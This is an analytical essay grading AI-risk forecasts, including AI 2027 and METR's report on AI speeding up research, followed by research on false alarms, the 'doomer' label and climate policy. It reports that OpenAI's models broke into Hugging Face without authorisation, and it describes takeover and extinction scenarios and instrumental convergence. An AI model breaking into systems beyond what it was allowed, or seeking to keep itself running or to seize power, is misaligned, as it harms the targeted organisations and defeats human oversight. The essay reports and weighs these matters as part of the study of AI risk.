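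Part of the reason is that AI risk researchers rarely give early dates. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton expected AI smarter than people within 5 to 20 years, so his forecast can't fail before 2043. The defender proposed a shorter deadline for the whole field. She wrote that if no AI able to take power from humanity appears within ten years, it will be fair to say that AI risk researchers cried wolf.

### AI 2027, graded by its authors

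The most detailed set of dated claims is *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small non-profit. In it, a fictional company called OpenBrain automates its programming, then its research, and reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. In one ending, the AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

*AI 2027* is part scenario and part forecast. Eli Lifland, a co-author, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for something so detailed, and that its timeline was close to the median estimate of the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, when they began writing. By the time they published it, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* carried the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". Scott Alexander, a co-author and so a friendly judge, wrote there that Kokotajlo had earned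 attention with a 2021 post about the next five years of AI, in which he "got it all right". Alexander then listed some misses. Kokotajlo had dated American limits on chip exports to mid-2024, but they came in late 2022, and he expected a rise in AI propaganda that didn't happen.

In early 2026 the authors graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. For each number they worked out how fast reality was moving compared with the story, so that 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) includes these results:

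| Measure | In the story | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Date of a $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's lead over rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The bug-fixing score had started at 72%, so AI made about a fifth of the predicted gain. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures the longest task an AI can usually finish, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. Progress on this measure was 1.04 times as fast as one central projection from the forecast's model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the graph first published with the forecast, which contained an error.

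They put the overall pace at about 65% of the story's. The average across all 15 predictions was 75% and the median was 84%, but 7 of the 15 were about computing power, and they didn't want those to dominate. They chose the lower figure and published the spreadsheet, which makes the self-grading easier to trust. They graded the story's descriptions more generously, for example its description of AI assistants that impress in demonstrations and then bungle tasks, but they acknowledge that some of these predictions were easy.

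The story puts the take-off, the period from automated programming to superintelligence, between 21 and 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, the take-off would fall between 32 and 51 months after publication, or from late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors also expected growth in computing power to slow, which moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

Their own forecasts then moved back toward earlier dates. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026), Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" went from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using it. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved that date slightly earlier again. They also added methods based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers, because they had come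 to see huge weaknesses in relying on METR's measure alone. On 10 November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed down. They mean an AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

A critic can fairly say that researchers whose forecasts shift by a year or more within months don't know the date. But unlike prophets who only ever postpone, these researchers moved their dates later after a year of slow progress and earlier after a fast one, and they explained each change.

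### How much AI is speeding up AI research

The November change followed a METR report. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded on 5 November that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. They judged progress by scores on well-specified tests. Lifland and colleagues report that METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and that it guessed AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Attributing 80% of a twofold speed-up to AI gives a factor of about 1.7 (2^0.8), which is five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

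Lifland and colleagues have to rely on METR's judgment, because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the data could have helped competitors. He agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR also needs Anthropic's permission to do such work. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better concrete evidence.

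In the AI-driven take-off that AI risk researchers fear, each improvement in AI speeds up research enough to produce the next improvement even sooner. A one-time speed-up isn't enough. If AI did half of all research work instantly and couldn't do the other half, research would go twice as fast and then get no faster. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. So far, nobody has publicly shown a speed-up that sustains itself.

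*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, also gives evidence against a take-off in 2027. It compares such forecasts with data from OpenAI and Google on the work their own staff give to AI. The tasks that AI could finish there were much shorter than benchmarks suggest. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI could finish with 80% reliability also grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* or METR's trend would predict. Naam thinks benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, whereas real work is messy. His findings don't directly contradict METR's, because he had little or no Anthropic data and METR studied only Anthropic. But METR relied on test scores, the kind of evidence he distrusts.

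Mowshowitz, who is very worried about AI, also thinks some people overreacted. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

### Sacks's post, a year later

On 9 August 2025, two days after OpenAI released GPT-5, David Sacks wrote that the "Doomer narratives were wrong". He said they had predicted a rapid take-off in which the leading AI would improve itself, pull far ahead of its rivals and quickly become a godlike superintelligence. Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* reprints his post. The economist Tyler Cowen, who runs the blog, agreed with Sacks and found the replies to him unconvincing.

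In 2008 Yudkowsky had predicted something like a sudden take-off, but Garfinkel noted in 2022 that many people in the field had since lost confidence in the idea. *AI 2027* does describe a take-off, but sets it in 2027. So Sacks's argument in August 2025 could refute only people who had expected a take-off by then, and he named none.

His main evidence was that the leading models scored about the same and kept overtaking one another, which "shouldn't be possible if one achieves rapid take-off". He was right about the models, as the scenario team conceded when it found a lead of 0 to 2 months. He was also right that overtaking shows no company had taken off yet, but it is much weaker evidence about what happens later. A company two months ahead has two months' worth of extra progress at the normal pace, but twenty months' worth if AI makes research ten times faster, unless its rivals speed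 up just as much.

The race still looked close in late 2026, and the speed-up may not be confined to one company. *2027*, a personal newsletter by The Random Archivist, quotes Google co-founder Sergey Brin as saying that Google too was getting onto the "treadmill" of self-improvement. However, the similarity of companies' public models has become weaker evidence of a close race. Mowshowitz cites forecaster Peter Wildeford, who observes that companies have stronger models they haven't released, and that the acceleration shows up only when those are included.

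Sacks also argued that five strong American companies create a balance of power, so no single AI can turn everyone into paperclips. This is a good answer to the fear that one company will rule the world, but not to the fear of losing control, because several companies could each lose control of their own systems, and close rivals have more reason to hurry. His post also makes market forecasts about cheap open models and small firms that build specialised products. He may well be right about these, but they have little to do with catastrophe.

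His strongest point was that AI models were "still at zero" in setting their own objectives. People had to prompt them heavily, check the output and repeat the process. Naam's data suggest that much of this was still true in late 2026. But in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face without authorisation. They chose a step that their instructions didn't cover, though nobody has shown that they invented a purpose of their own.

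Sacks hedged more than his opening line suggests. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* quotes his caveat that the race was highly dynamic and "could change". His description of the market has held up well, but his claim that the world was seeing "the opposite" of self-improvement looks wrong now if METR is even roughly right about Anthropic.

### Forecasts that were too low

The Hugging Face break-in is among the clearest cases of a warning that partly came true. AI risk researchers had argued for years that capable systems might overstep their limits while pursuing a goal. In *AI 2027*, the training that teaches an AI to write code and browse the web also makes it a good hacker. The *AI 2027* team graded that passage in early 2026 and said AI was very strong at helping human hackers, but that it was unclear how well it could do alone. Within months, the break-in showed that AI could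 hack on its own. The case is still a long way from a takeover, and the models were already trying to break into things because they were being tested on hacking. It supports the claim that AI agents will cross boundaries, but it is little evidence about whether one would try to seize power.

Sceptics and expert panels have also made errors, often by expecting too little of AI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on short-range questions, to make forecasts about AI. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported gold-level scores in July 2025. The superforecasters also gave a 9.3% chance that AI would reach the score it did on a standard set of harder school mathematics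 problems, and the experts gave 21.4%.

Yudkowsky did better on that question. In 2021 he put the chance of Olympiad gold by 2025 at 16% or more, against 8% from Paul Christiano, another AI risk researcher, who expected smoother progress. One question can't make up for his missed dates of 1999 and 2001, but it is part of his record. The superforecasters' low figure also matters because they put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at well under 1%. People who misjudge how fast AI improves may also misjudge its danger, though the first error doesn't imply the second.

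Expert forecasters have also overshot. In a survey about 2025, they predicted a score of 88% on the bug-fixing test by the end of that year, and the actual score was 81%. But they underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to give higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later, so an overshoot counts more against the first group.

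AI risk researchers' forecasts were too low in 2026 as well. After GPT-5, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowered the odds of fully automated AI research before 2028. According to Mowshowitz, Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up AI research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's team hadn't expected a large speed-up either. People who always exaggerate wouldn't have made forecasts that were too low.

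### The charge from Marcus and Mock

Casey Mock, who writes the newsletter *Tomorrow's Mess*, made the harshest case against the whole record in March 2026, during a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. New Savanna's *The unexpected consequences of Doomer propaganda* (2026) quotes him at length. He says the doomers' forecasts have been "nearly without exception, wrong", because the future they imagine keeps failing to arrive. He also blames them for the dispute. He says Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, had heard for years that whoever controls AI controls the future, and compares his behaviour to that of a child who has watched too many Happy Meal adverts and then passes a McDonald's.

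Marcus agrees in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*. In his account, Dario Amodei refused to let the Pentagon use Anthropic's AI for mass surveillance or for autonomous drones without human oversight, and Sam Altman signed a looser contract instead. Marcus thinks people who wanted to slow AI down sped it up by announcing that human-level AI was imminent, because this enriched the companies and helped convince the White House that the nation's survival depended on the technology. He also fears that nobody will listen when the danger is real.

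Neither of them lists the forecasts and their outcomes, so a reader can't check "nearly without exception". The forecasts that someone has graded look different. Capabilities arrived somewhat later than predicted, and revenue slightly earlier. Richard Hanania makes a better criticism in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*. He writes that people who predicted rapid improvement "have clearly been correct", but asks where the predicted growth, job losses and upheaval in daily life are. Defenders can answer that most of the harms the researchers warn about depend on AI that doesn't exist yet. That is true of extinction, but it is a weaker defence for anyone who predicted upheaval by now.

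Marcus has also made forecasts. In summer 2025 he listed about a dozen weaknesses of language models, such as poor reasoning and no reliable sense of the world, and wrote that expecting all of them to be solved in 24 to 36 months "beggars belief". That window runs to mid-2028, so his forecast, like the ones he attacks, is still unresolved. He also saw no evidence that AI could outcompete scientists and technologists except in menial work like finishing lines of code. METR's report, if right, is some evidence that AI now does more than that.

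The charge that AI risk researchers fed the AI race has better evidence than Mock offers. In 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate the arrival of human-level AI, by getting people interested in it and helping DeepMind to find funding. Altman runs a company that Yudkowsky wants to stop, which may have influenced his claim, but the help to DeepMind is well documented. The link to Hegseth is guesswork. A defence department has obvious uses for software that can sift intelligence and write code, and Marcus says only that hype was "perhaps in part" the cause. If AI risk researchers did speed up the race, that would be a serious failure of strategy, but their warnings could still be true.

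### Keeping a fair score

A fair scorecard would start with every forecast made in a given period, including the sceptics' forecasts. *2025 in AI predictions*, a forum post, comes close. Elon Musk claimed that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, which the post rates as mostly false. A researcher gave a 60% chance that a model would solve one of mathematics' million-dollar problems that year, which it rates as false. The same list also grades Marcus's predictions.

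A dated forecast of harm should be judged against a rival forecast. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) quotes Buck Shlegeris, who works on AI safety at Redwood Research, as writing in November 2026 that there was "maybe 20%" chance that misaligned AI would stop people from going about life normally within a year. Suppose a sceptic says 1%, and an observer starts out giving each forecaster a 50% chance of being right. Shlegeris gave a quiet year an 80% chance and the sceptic gave it 99%, so after one quiet year the observer's confidence in Shlegeris should fall only to 45%. If both repeated their forecasts through five quiet years, it would fall to about 26%. A disaster that left observers alive would raise it from 50% to about 95% after a single year.

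One quiet year will prove very little against a researcher who gave a 20% chance of disaster that year, and critics who say otherwise in November 2027 will be wrong. Several quiet years would be real evidence against anyone who kept saying 20%. If ten researchers give the same figure for the same year, their forecasts count as one test, because they will all be right or wrong together. Christiano now says there is a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster will kill very large numbers of people or someone will overthrow the government. He should give a number, since "reasonable" could mean 5% or 40%.

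Claims about what an AI system would do if it were built can't be scored until someone builds it, but predictions about the earlier steps can. Researchers who expect AI systems to overstep their limits more often as they become more capable can state how often, on which tests and by when. Someone other than the forecaster should then grade the predictions and record any action that may have prevented the harm.

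AI risk researchers' forecasting record matters to people who can't judge the arguments themselves and have to decide whom to trust. Mowshowitz, however, writes that the important thing is what happens next, not past predictive failures.

Two conflicting forecasts for 2027 offer a good test. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025), which calls *AI 2027* "way off", predicts that by the end of that year nothing particularly scary will have happened and AI will still not be meaningfully improving itself. Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided there is no substantial deliberate slowdown. Before the year ends, both sides should agree on what would count as such a slowdown and what would count as scary, since some people would already include the break-in at Hugging Face.

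## What false alarms and labels do to public belief

Many more people will hear that the doomers have been wrong before than the few who will read a scorecard of AI forecasts, and even a weak argument can change minds. Listeners might respond less to a warning because they remember earlier false alarms (the cry-wolf effect), or they might trust a speaker less because someone has called that person a doomer. Most of the evidence on false alarms comes from weather forecasting, where warnings are frequent and people soon find out whether they were right.

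### Tornado warnings

Forecasters have long worried that false tornado warnings make people complacent. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, tested whether false alarms were associated with more deaths and injuries. They calculated the false-alarm ratio, the share of warnings not followed by a tornado, for each part of the United States. They then compared casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004, holding other measured factors constant.

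Tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with a higher false-alarm ratio. An increase of one standard deviation, a typical difference between areas, was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths and 14% to 32% more expected injuries. The size of the effect depended on how the researchers defined the areas and periods, but they found it each time. They estimated that the national fall in false alarms over the study period cut deaths by 4% to 11%. They also concluded that forecasters could not save lives just by issuing warnings more readily, because the extra false alarms would cancel the benefit of detecting more tornadoes.

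Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, got a different result from four surveys in the south-eastern United States, with 4,162 respondents. Neither the actual false-alarm ratio in a person's county nor the number of warnings predicted whether that person took shelter. They report that about 75% of American tornado warnings are false alarms, but residents thought the warnings were more accurate than that, and their estimates were unrelated to the actual ratio in their county.

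The two results differ partly because they measure different things. Casualty records don't show whether anyone died because they had stopped believing warnings, and areas with many false alarms may also have weaker houses or harder-to-spot tornadoes that the comparison didn't account for. Surveys record what people say they do, which may be braver or more sensible than what they actually do. Oddly, survey respondents who thought false alarms were common were more likely to shelter, as were those who thought warnings were accurate. Perhaps people who follow the weather closely both notice the errors and act on the warnings.

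### A game about icy roads

An experiment can separate the effect of false alarms from other differences between places. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had students play the manager of a road maintenance company. LeClerc's 2014 University of Washington dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, gives the details. On each of 60 nights, players saw a temperature forecast and decided whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000 of pretend money, and leaving the roads unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000. Salting therefore made financial sense whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20%, although most of those nights would turn out mild.

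LeClerc and Joslyn gave most players a computer aid that advised them when to salt. They varied how cautious the aid was, which changed the number of false alarms. For every player, the temperature fell to freezing on 18 of the 60 nights.

| Aid advised salting when the chance of freezing reached | Nights it advised salting | False alarms | Freezing nights it missed | Players' trust (1–6) | Compliance score |
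|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

A compliance score of 1 means that players' choices matched the advice no more often than they would have without it. There was a small cry-wolf effect, with trust rising as false alarms became rarer. The players gave their highest trust rating to an aid that missed 11 of the 18 freezing nights, though they didn't follow it. The experiment also tested no aid with a low false-alarm rate, since even the one that advised salting least often was wrong on 53% of the nights when it did so.

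Telling players the probability of freezing helped more than reducing false alarms. With the aid set at 20%, adding the probability raised the compliance score from 1.11 to 1.20 and average trust from 2.42 to 2.83, although the difference in trust could be due to chance. Raising the aid's setting from 20% to 30% made no reliable difference to either. Someone who hears "30% chance of ice" has less reason to feel cheated by a mild night than someone who was only told to salt.

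In LeClerc's earlier experiments, however, when the chance of freezing was about 17% to 23%, players who saw the probability salted less often than players who saw only the expected temperature, even though salting was the better choice. Evan Hubinger's "more than 10%" could have the same effect on listeners who think of 10% as a small number. Giving players both the probability and a recommendation worked best. LeClerc also found that players who started with a run of inaccurate forecasts did not regain their trust when the forecasts improved.

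Players in the salting game received between 15 and 56 warnings from a single source, depending on how cautious the aid was, and learned the result each time. Hardly anyone has lived through a comparable series of AI warnings, since most of the predicted dates haven't arrived. People who make the failed-prediction argument instead cite other people's false alarms, such as Paul Ehrlich's predictions of famine and the exaggerated fears about Y2K. Neither the tornado research nor the salting game tested whether one forecaster's errors reduce trust in a different forecaster on a different subject, which is the effect the argument would need to have.

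### Trust after Climategate

Climate change is a closer comparison, because the danger is slow and critics accuse those who warn about it of exaggerating. Labroots (2021) quotes David Rode as saying that a string of failed apocalyptic forecasts "can undermine the public's trust in the underlying science." This is plausible, but Rode and Fischbeck studied the forecasts and did not test what readers thought of them.

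The best natural test is Climategate, the release of climate scientists' private emails in November 2009, shortly before the IPCC admitted its error about Himalayan glaciers. In *Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust*, Leiserowitz, Maibach and colleagues (2012) surveyed 2,164 American adults a year before the emails appeared and 1,001 about six weeks after, and they also give figures for May 2011.

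| Share of Americans who | Autumn 2008 | New year 2010 | May 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| think global warming is happening | 71% | 57% | 64% |
| think people are mostly causing it | 57% | 47% | 47% |
| are worried about it | 63% | 50% | 52% |
| trust scientists as a source on it | 83% | 74% | 76% |

Climategate caused only part of these large drops. Gallup had already found belief falling in spring 2009, months before the emails became public. Unemployment had risen from 6.6% to 10%, and newspapers and television had cut their climate coverage. Only 29% of Americans had heard of the scandal, and about a quarter had followed it at all.

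Of those who had followed the story, 53%, or about 13% of all adults, said it had lowered their trust in climate scientists. Most were already inclined to distrust them. Among followers of the story, 80% of conservatives said they had lost trust, against 9% of liberals. A strongly individualistic outlook, which tends to go with dislike of government regulation, predicted the loss even better than conservative politics did. People who already distrusted climate scientists may have used the question to say so again, in which case 13% is too high.

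Climategate's effect on trust in scientists probably faded. Leiserowitz and colleagues mention two national polls, taken two weeks apart in late 2009, that found an 11% drop in trust in what scientists say about the environment. But *Trust in Scientists*, by Stanford University's Political Psychology Research Group, describes surveys in which 72% of Americans had at least moderate trust in those statements in 2006 and 74% did in 2020. In June 2010, about a third of Americans remembered hearing of Climategate, but 71% of that third could recall nothing about the emails. Only 9% of the public said the affair showed that climate scientists should not be trusted.

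William Anderegg and Gregory Goldsmith used Google searches to measure how long the public stayed interested. Kelly (2014), in *Public interest in climate change unshaken by scandal, but unstirred by science*, reports that searches for "climategate" halved every six days and fell to a tenth of their peak after 22 days. Interest in the golfer Tiger Woods's affair, which broke at about the same time, faded at the same speed. Searches for "global warming hoax" were more common in the year before the two controversies than in the year after.

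However, search counts are weak evidence of belief. Carbon Brief pointed out that somebody who looks up an alleged hoax may want evidence of wrongdoing or may want a rebuttal, and Anderegg and Goldsmith say in their paper that the data can't show whether opinions changed. DeSmog's *Climate Deniers Still Tout Debunked Conspiracy 5 Years On* (2014) describes later research that found sceptical blogs' interest in the emails still growing after the wider public had lost interest. A failed forecast may therefore have most of its effect on people who already disagree with the forecaster, by giving them something to cite for years.

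Experiments on climate messages also suggest that audiences are forgiving when scientists are candid. Stanford News (2019) describes one in which 1,174 Americans read a prediction of sea-level rise that gave only the most likely figure, added the worst case, or added both the best and worst cases. Readers trusted the scientists more when they gave the full range. Adding only the worst case, as alarming headlines do, did not increase trust. The benefit of the full range disappeared when the scientists added that storm surges made the total effect impossible to quantify. That would be a problem for AI risk researchers, who can offer a range but would have to admit that nobody knows how to calculate it.

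### Being called an alarmist

Critics who use the label presumably hope listeners will discount the speaker. No published experiment seems to have compared how people respond to the same AI warning when the speaker is introduced as a "doomer" and when the speaker is introduced neutrally. People have used such labels in the climate debate for much longer, but *Labeling opinions in the climate debate*, a review of research on terms such as "skeptic" and "alarmist", mainly argues that they make the debate more combative.

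The closest test of whether a label like "doomer" changes belief is a 2016 study of the label "conspiracy theory" by the psychologist Michael Wood. In two experiments, with 150 and 802 people, he described the same claims either as conspiracy theories or in more neutral terms. The label made no difference to how much people believed the claims. If "doomer" works the same way, listeners mostly learn from it what the speaker already thinks of the claim.

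Stereotypes do seem to matter when people have more than a label to go on. In experiments published in 2013, Nadia Bashir and colleagues at the University of Toronto gave participants an article urging greener habits. Participants were less willing to follow the advice when the author's profile matched the stereotype of an angry protester. By analogy, describing a doomer as a crank who has read too much science fiction might do more damage than the word alone.

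Doubting a speaker's credibility can lead people to doubt the claim too. *Learning from and about scientists (2024)*, an experiment with 2,545 Americans, tested messages about how many climate scientists agree that humans are warming the planet. Up to about 40% of the messages' effect on belief came from changes in how credible people found the scientists. A successful attack on credibility could therefore make a warning much less persuasive.

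Scientists also appear to have more room for advocacy than they fear. PsyPost's *Public may be more accepting of advocacy by climate scientists* (2017) reports an experiment in which a fictional scientist posted opinions on Facebook. In five of six cases, the posts harmed neither his credibility nor that of his colleagues. The exception was a call to build more nuclear power stations. That is mild advocacy, and a call to bomb data centres might harm credibility more.

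The label may have a stronger effect on the people it could be applied to. Stephan Lewandowsky and his colleagues argued that climate scientists may soften their language to avoid seeming alarmist. AI researchers may feel similar pressure. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)? (2025)*, a survey of 111 AI experts, describes the online debate as having turned tribal, with "doomer" and "accelerationist" used as insults. Even so, 78% of those experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same steps, such as keeping themselves running. Many of the experts who reject the warnings may therefore not have heard one of the main arguments for them.

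The label's effect may depend on politics. Climategate damaged trust mainly among conservatives, whose distrust of climate science was already part of a wider outlook. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), who surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, describe AI as not yet strongly polarizing. A label that people use to tell which side they are on has less effect when most of them haven't picked a side. AI could become more polarizing, since David Sacks used the label while advising the president.

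### How people respond to extinction warnings

Philip Ball and other critics say that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested this in 2025 in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines about catastrophic risk from AI, about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe and no less worried about present harms. People were more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe throughout.

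This result is evidence against the charge of distraction, but only within a single sitting. It doesn't show whether the warnings distract newspapers, which have limited space, or legislators, who have limited time. The warnings still raised concern in 2025, which also counts against any claim that the public has become numb to doomers.

Past false alarms don't appear to be the main reason people reject extinction warnings. Rethink Priorities found in 2023 that 59% of Americans agreed with the one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. It then asked people who disagreed why. The most common answer was that other problems mattered more. Another 23.4% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, and smaller groups said that people would stay in control of AI or that it wasn't capable enough to do harm. Some may have had past false alarms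 in mind without saying so.

Evidence of a danger seems to persuade people more than warnings from famous names. Engagious (2026), a consultancy, ran focus groups that August on how to talk about AI risk. The first round used warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, and participants treated the dangers as conjecture. The second round instead used a plain account of how OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard of the break-in, many were horrified, and warnings about future problems no longer struck them as fearmongering. Focus groups are small, and the consultancy was looking for messages that would build support for regulation. Still, its finding fits the weather research, because a correct warning is an obvious way to regain trust lost through false alarms.

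### Concern about AI since 2023

If the label had persuaded the public, concern about AI should have dropped after the word caught on in spring 2023. For several years, the Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both.

| Pew survey | More concerned than excited |
|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% |
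| December 2022 | 38% |
| August 2023 | 52% |
| August 2024 | 51% |
| June 2025 | 50% |

Public concern about AI rose steeply just as "doomer" was entering the AI debate and has barely changed since. The label surely didn't cause the rise. OpenAI had released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, which gave people a reason to be concerned and the two camps more to argue about.

Gallup and Bentley University asked a different question. In 2023, 40% of Americans said AI does more harm than good, but only 31% did in 2024 and 2025. Most of that drop went to the middle answer, that AI does equal amounts of both. The "doomer" label could have caused the change, but so could millions of people trying a chatbot and finding it useful. Pew's figure hardly changed over the same period, so the result depends on the question.

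In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that the share of people who said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI rose from 62% in 2022–23 to 72% two years later. These figures measure demand for rules more than fear, but they don't suggest that people had stopped taking the risks seriously.

A national trend is a poor way to detect the effect of a label. If a fifth of Americans had come across "doomer" and one in ten of them had stopped being concerned as a result, Pew's figure would have fallen by 2 percentage points. That is the whole change between 2023 and 2025, and about what chance could produce. A flat trend rules out a large effect only if nothing else was raising concern, and better models, lost jobs and AI-generated fakes probably were. Sacks's claim that donors paid for Americans' distrust has the same weakness, because the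 trend can't separate the effect of donors' money from that of ChatGPT.

Pew's question also doesn't mention extinction. People may worry about AI because of their children's homework or their electricity bills, and someone who laughs at doomers can still be "more concerned than excited". Sacks's post against "Doomer narratives" came in August 2025, two months after the last survey in the table, so those figures can't show his campaign's effect. In April 2026 The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that most Americans supported government rules for AI, while most AI experts saw no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to humanity. By that September, large majorities opposed new data centres near their homes. These findings don't continue Pew's series, but they make it hard to argue that ridicule had ended the public's worries about AI.

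## Effects on climate funding and policy

Politicians can act on a charge of alarmism even if most of the public ignores it. Opponents of climate policy in the United States have made that charge for decades, long enough to check whether it has reduced funding for climate science or changed regulations.

A decision can be attributed to rhetoric only if three conditions hold. The decision-makers must have given the charge as a reason, in public or in private. The decision must have come soon after the charge. And rival causes, such as party control, industry lobbying, across-the-board budget cuts or a personal quarrel, must not explain the decision equally well. For example, if a governor closes a climate institute a week after one of its forecasts fails and blames the forecast, but closes the history institute on the same day, a broader cause such as budget cuts could explain both closures.

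The effects of the charge can be hard to separate from those of rival causes. In *Defeating Kyoto* (2003), the sociologists Aaron McCright and Riley Dunlap argued that conservative think tanks helped keep the United States out of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gas emissions, by disputing that global warming was a problem. Sceptical scientists testified to Congress far more often after Republicans won both houses in 1994, so the think tanks' arguments reached lawmakers through a change in party control. Justin Farrell, a sociologist at Yale, studied 164 organisations that opposed action on climate and about 40,000 of their texts from 1993 to 2013. He reported in 2016 that groups with corporate funding were more likely to have written polarising texts, though he didn't measure whether the texts changed any law. If decades of such writing helped make hostility to climate science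 a party position, some of the effect of party control is also an effect of that writing. The test can show whether a particular accusation changed a particular decision, but it will miss a slow effect like this.

### Research money and the vote on the IPCC

Federal spending on climate rose under presidents of both parties. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, put it at $2.4 billion in 1993 and $11.6 billion in 2014. Most of the growth went to cleaner energy technology. Spending on climate science rose from about $1.3 billion to roughly $2.5 billion, but prices rose by more than 60% over the same years, so the real increase was less than a fifth. Neither the wave of alarmism accusations in 2006 and 2007 nor the one that followed Climategate led to a lasting cut in the climate science budget, though the budget might have grown faster without them.

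The clearest attempt to punish the field came in February 2011, a month after Republicans took control of the House of Representatives. Blaine Luetkemeyer, a Missouri Republican, proposed barring all American funding for the IPCC. He said scientists had manipulated data so that "a small number of climate alarmists" could advance their agenda. The House passed his amendment 244 to 179, mostly along party lines.

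The accusation probably caused the House vote to ban funding for the IPCC. It was part of the stated reason for the amendment, and the Climategate emails had come out fifteen months earlier. The amendment could pass because Republicans had just won control of the House, and they were trying to cut about $60 billion from the whole budget. But the IPCC was an unlikely place to start looking for savings, since it had received only about $3 million a year from the United States over the previous decade. The Senate, which Democrats controlled, rejected the spending bill that contained the ban, and the ban never became law.

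Donald Trump's first budget director, Mick Mulvaney, said of climate change in 2017, "We're not spending money on that anymore." But Congress, with Republican majorities in both houses, kept paying for most of the research. In January 2026 Trump announced that the United States would leave the IPCC and 65 other international bodies. Many of the others had nothing to do with climate, so his general dislike of such bodies explains the decision at least as well as climate alarmism does.

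### The Gold Standard order

On 23 May 2025 Trump signed an executive order, "Restoring Gold Standard Science", which requires federal agencies to use science that is, among other things, reproducible and open about uncertainty. The order opens with examples of what it considers misuse of science by agencies, including guidance on reopening schools during the Covid pandemic, a fisheries agency's worst-case assumptions about the North Atlantic right whale, and the high-emissions scenario RCP8.5. According to the order, RCP8.5 rests on "highly unlikely assumptions" about coal, and scientists had warned that it was misleading to present it as a likely outcome.

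Both statements are fair, and the order turns the complaint into a rule. Agencies may rely on highly unlikely and overly precautionary scenarios only where the law requires it or the scenarios are otherwise pertinent. This is sensible for a central forecast but riskier for someone designing a dam, who needs to know about the extreme case, though an agency might be able to count that case as "pertinent". Thousands of scientists signed an open letter against the order. They objected mainly to its enforcement, because each agency head chooses a senior official, who may be a political appointee, to handle alleged violations and correct the agency's scientific statements.

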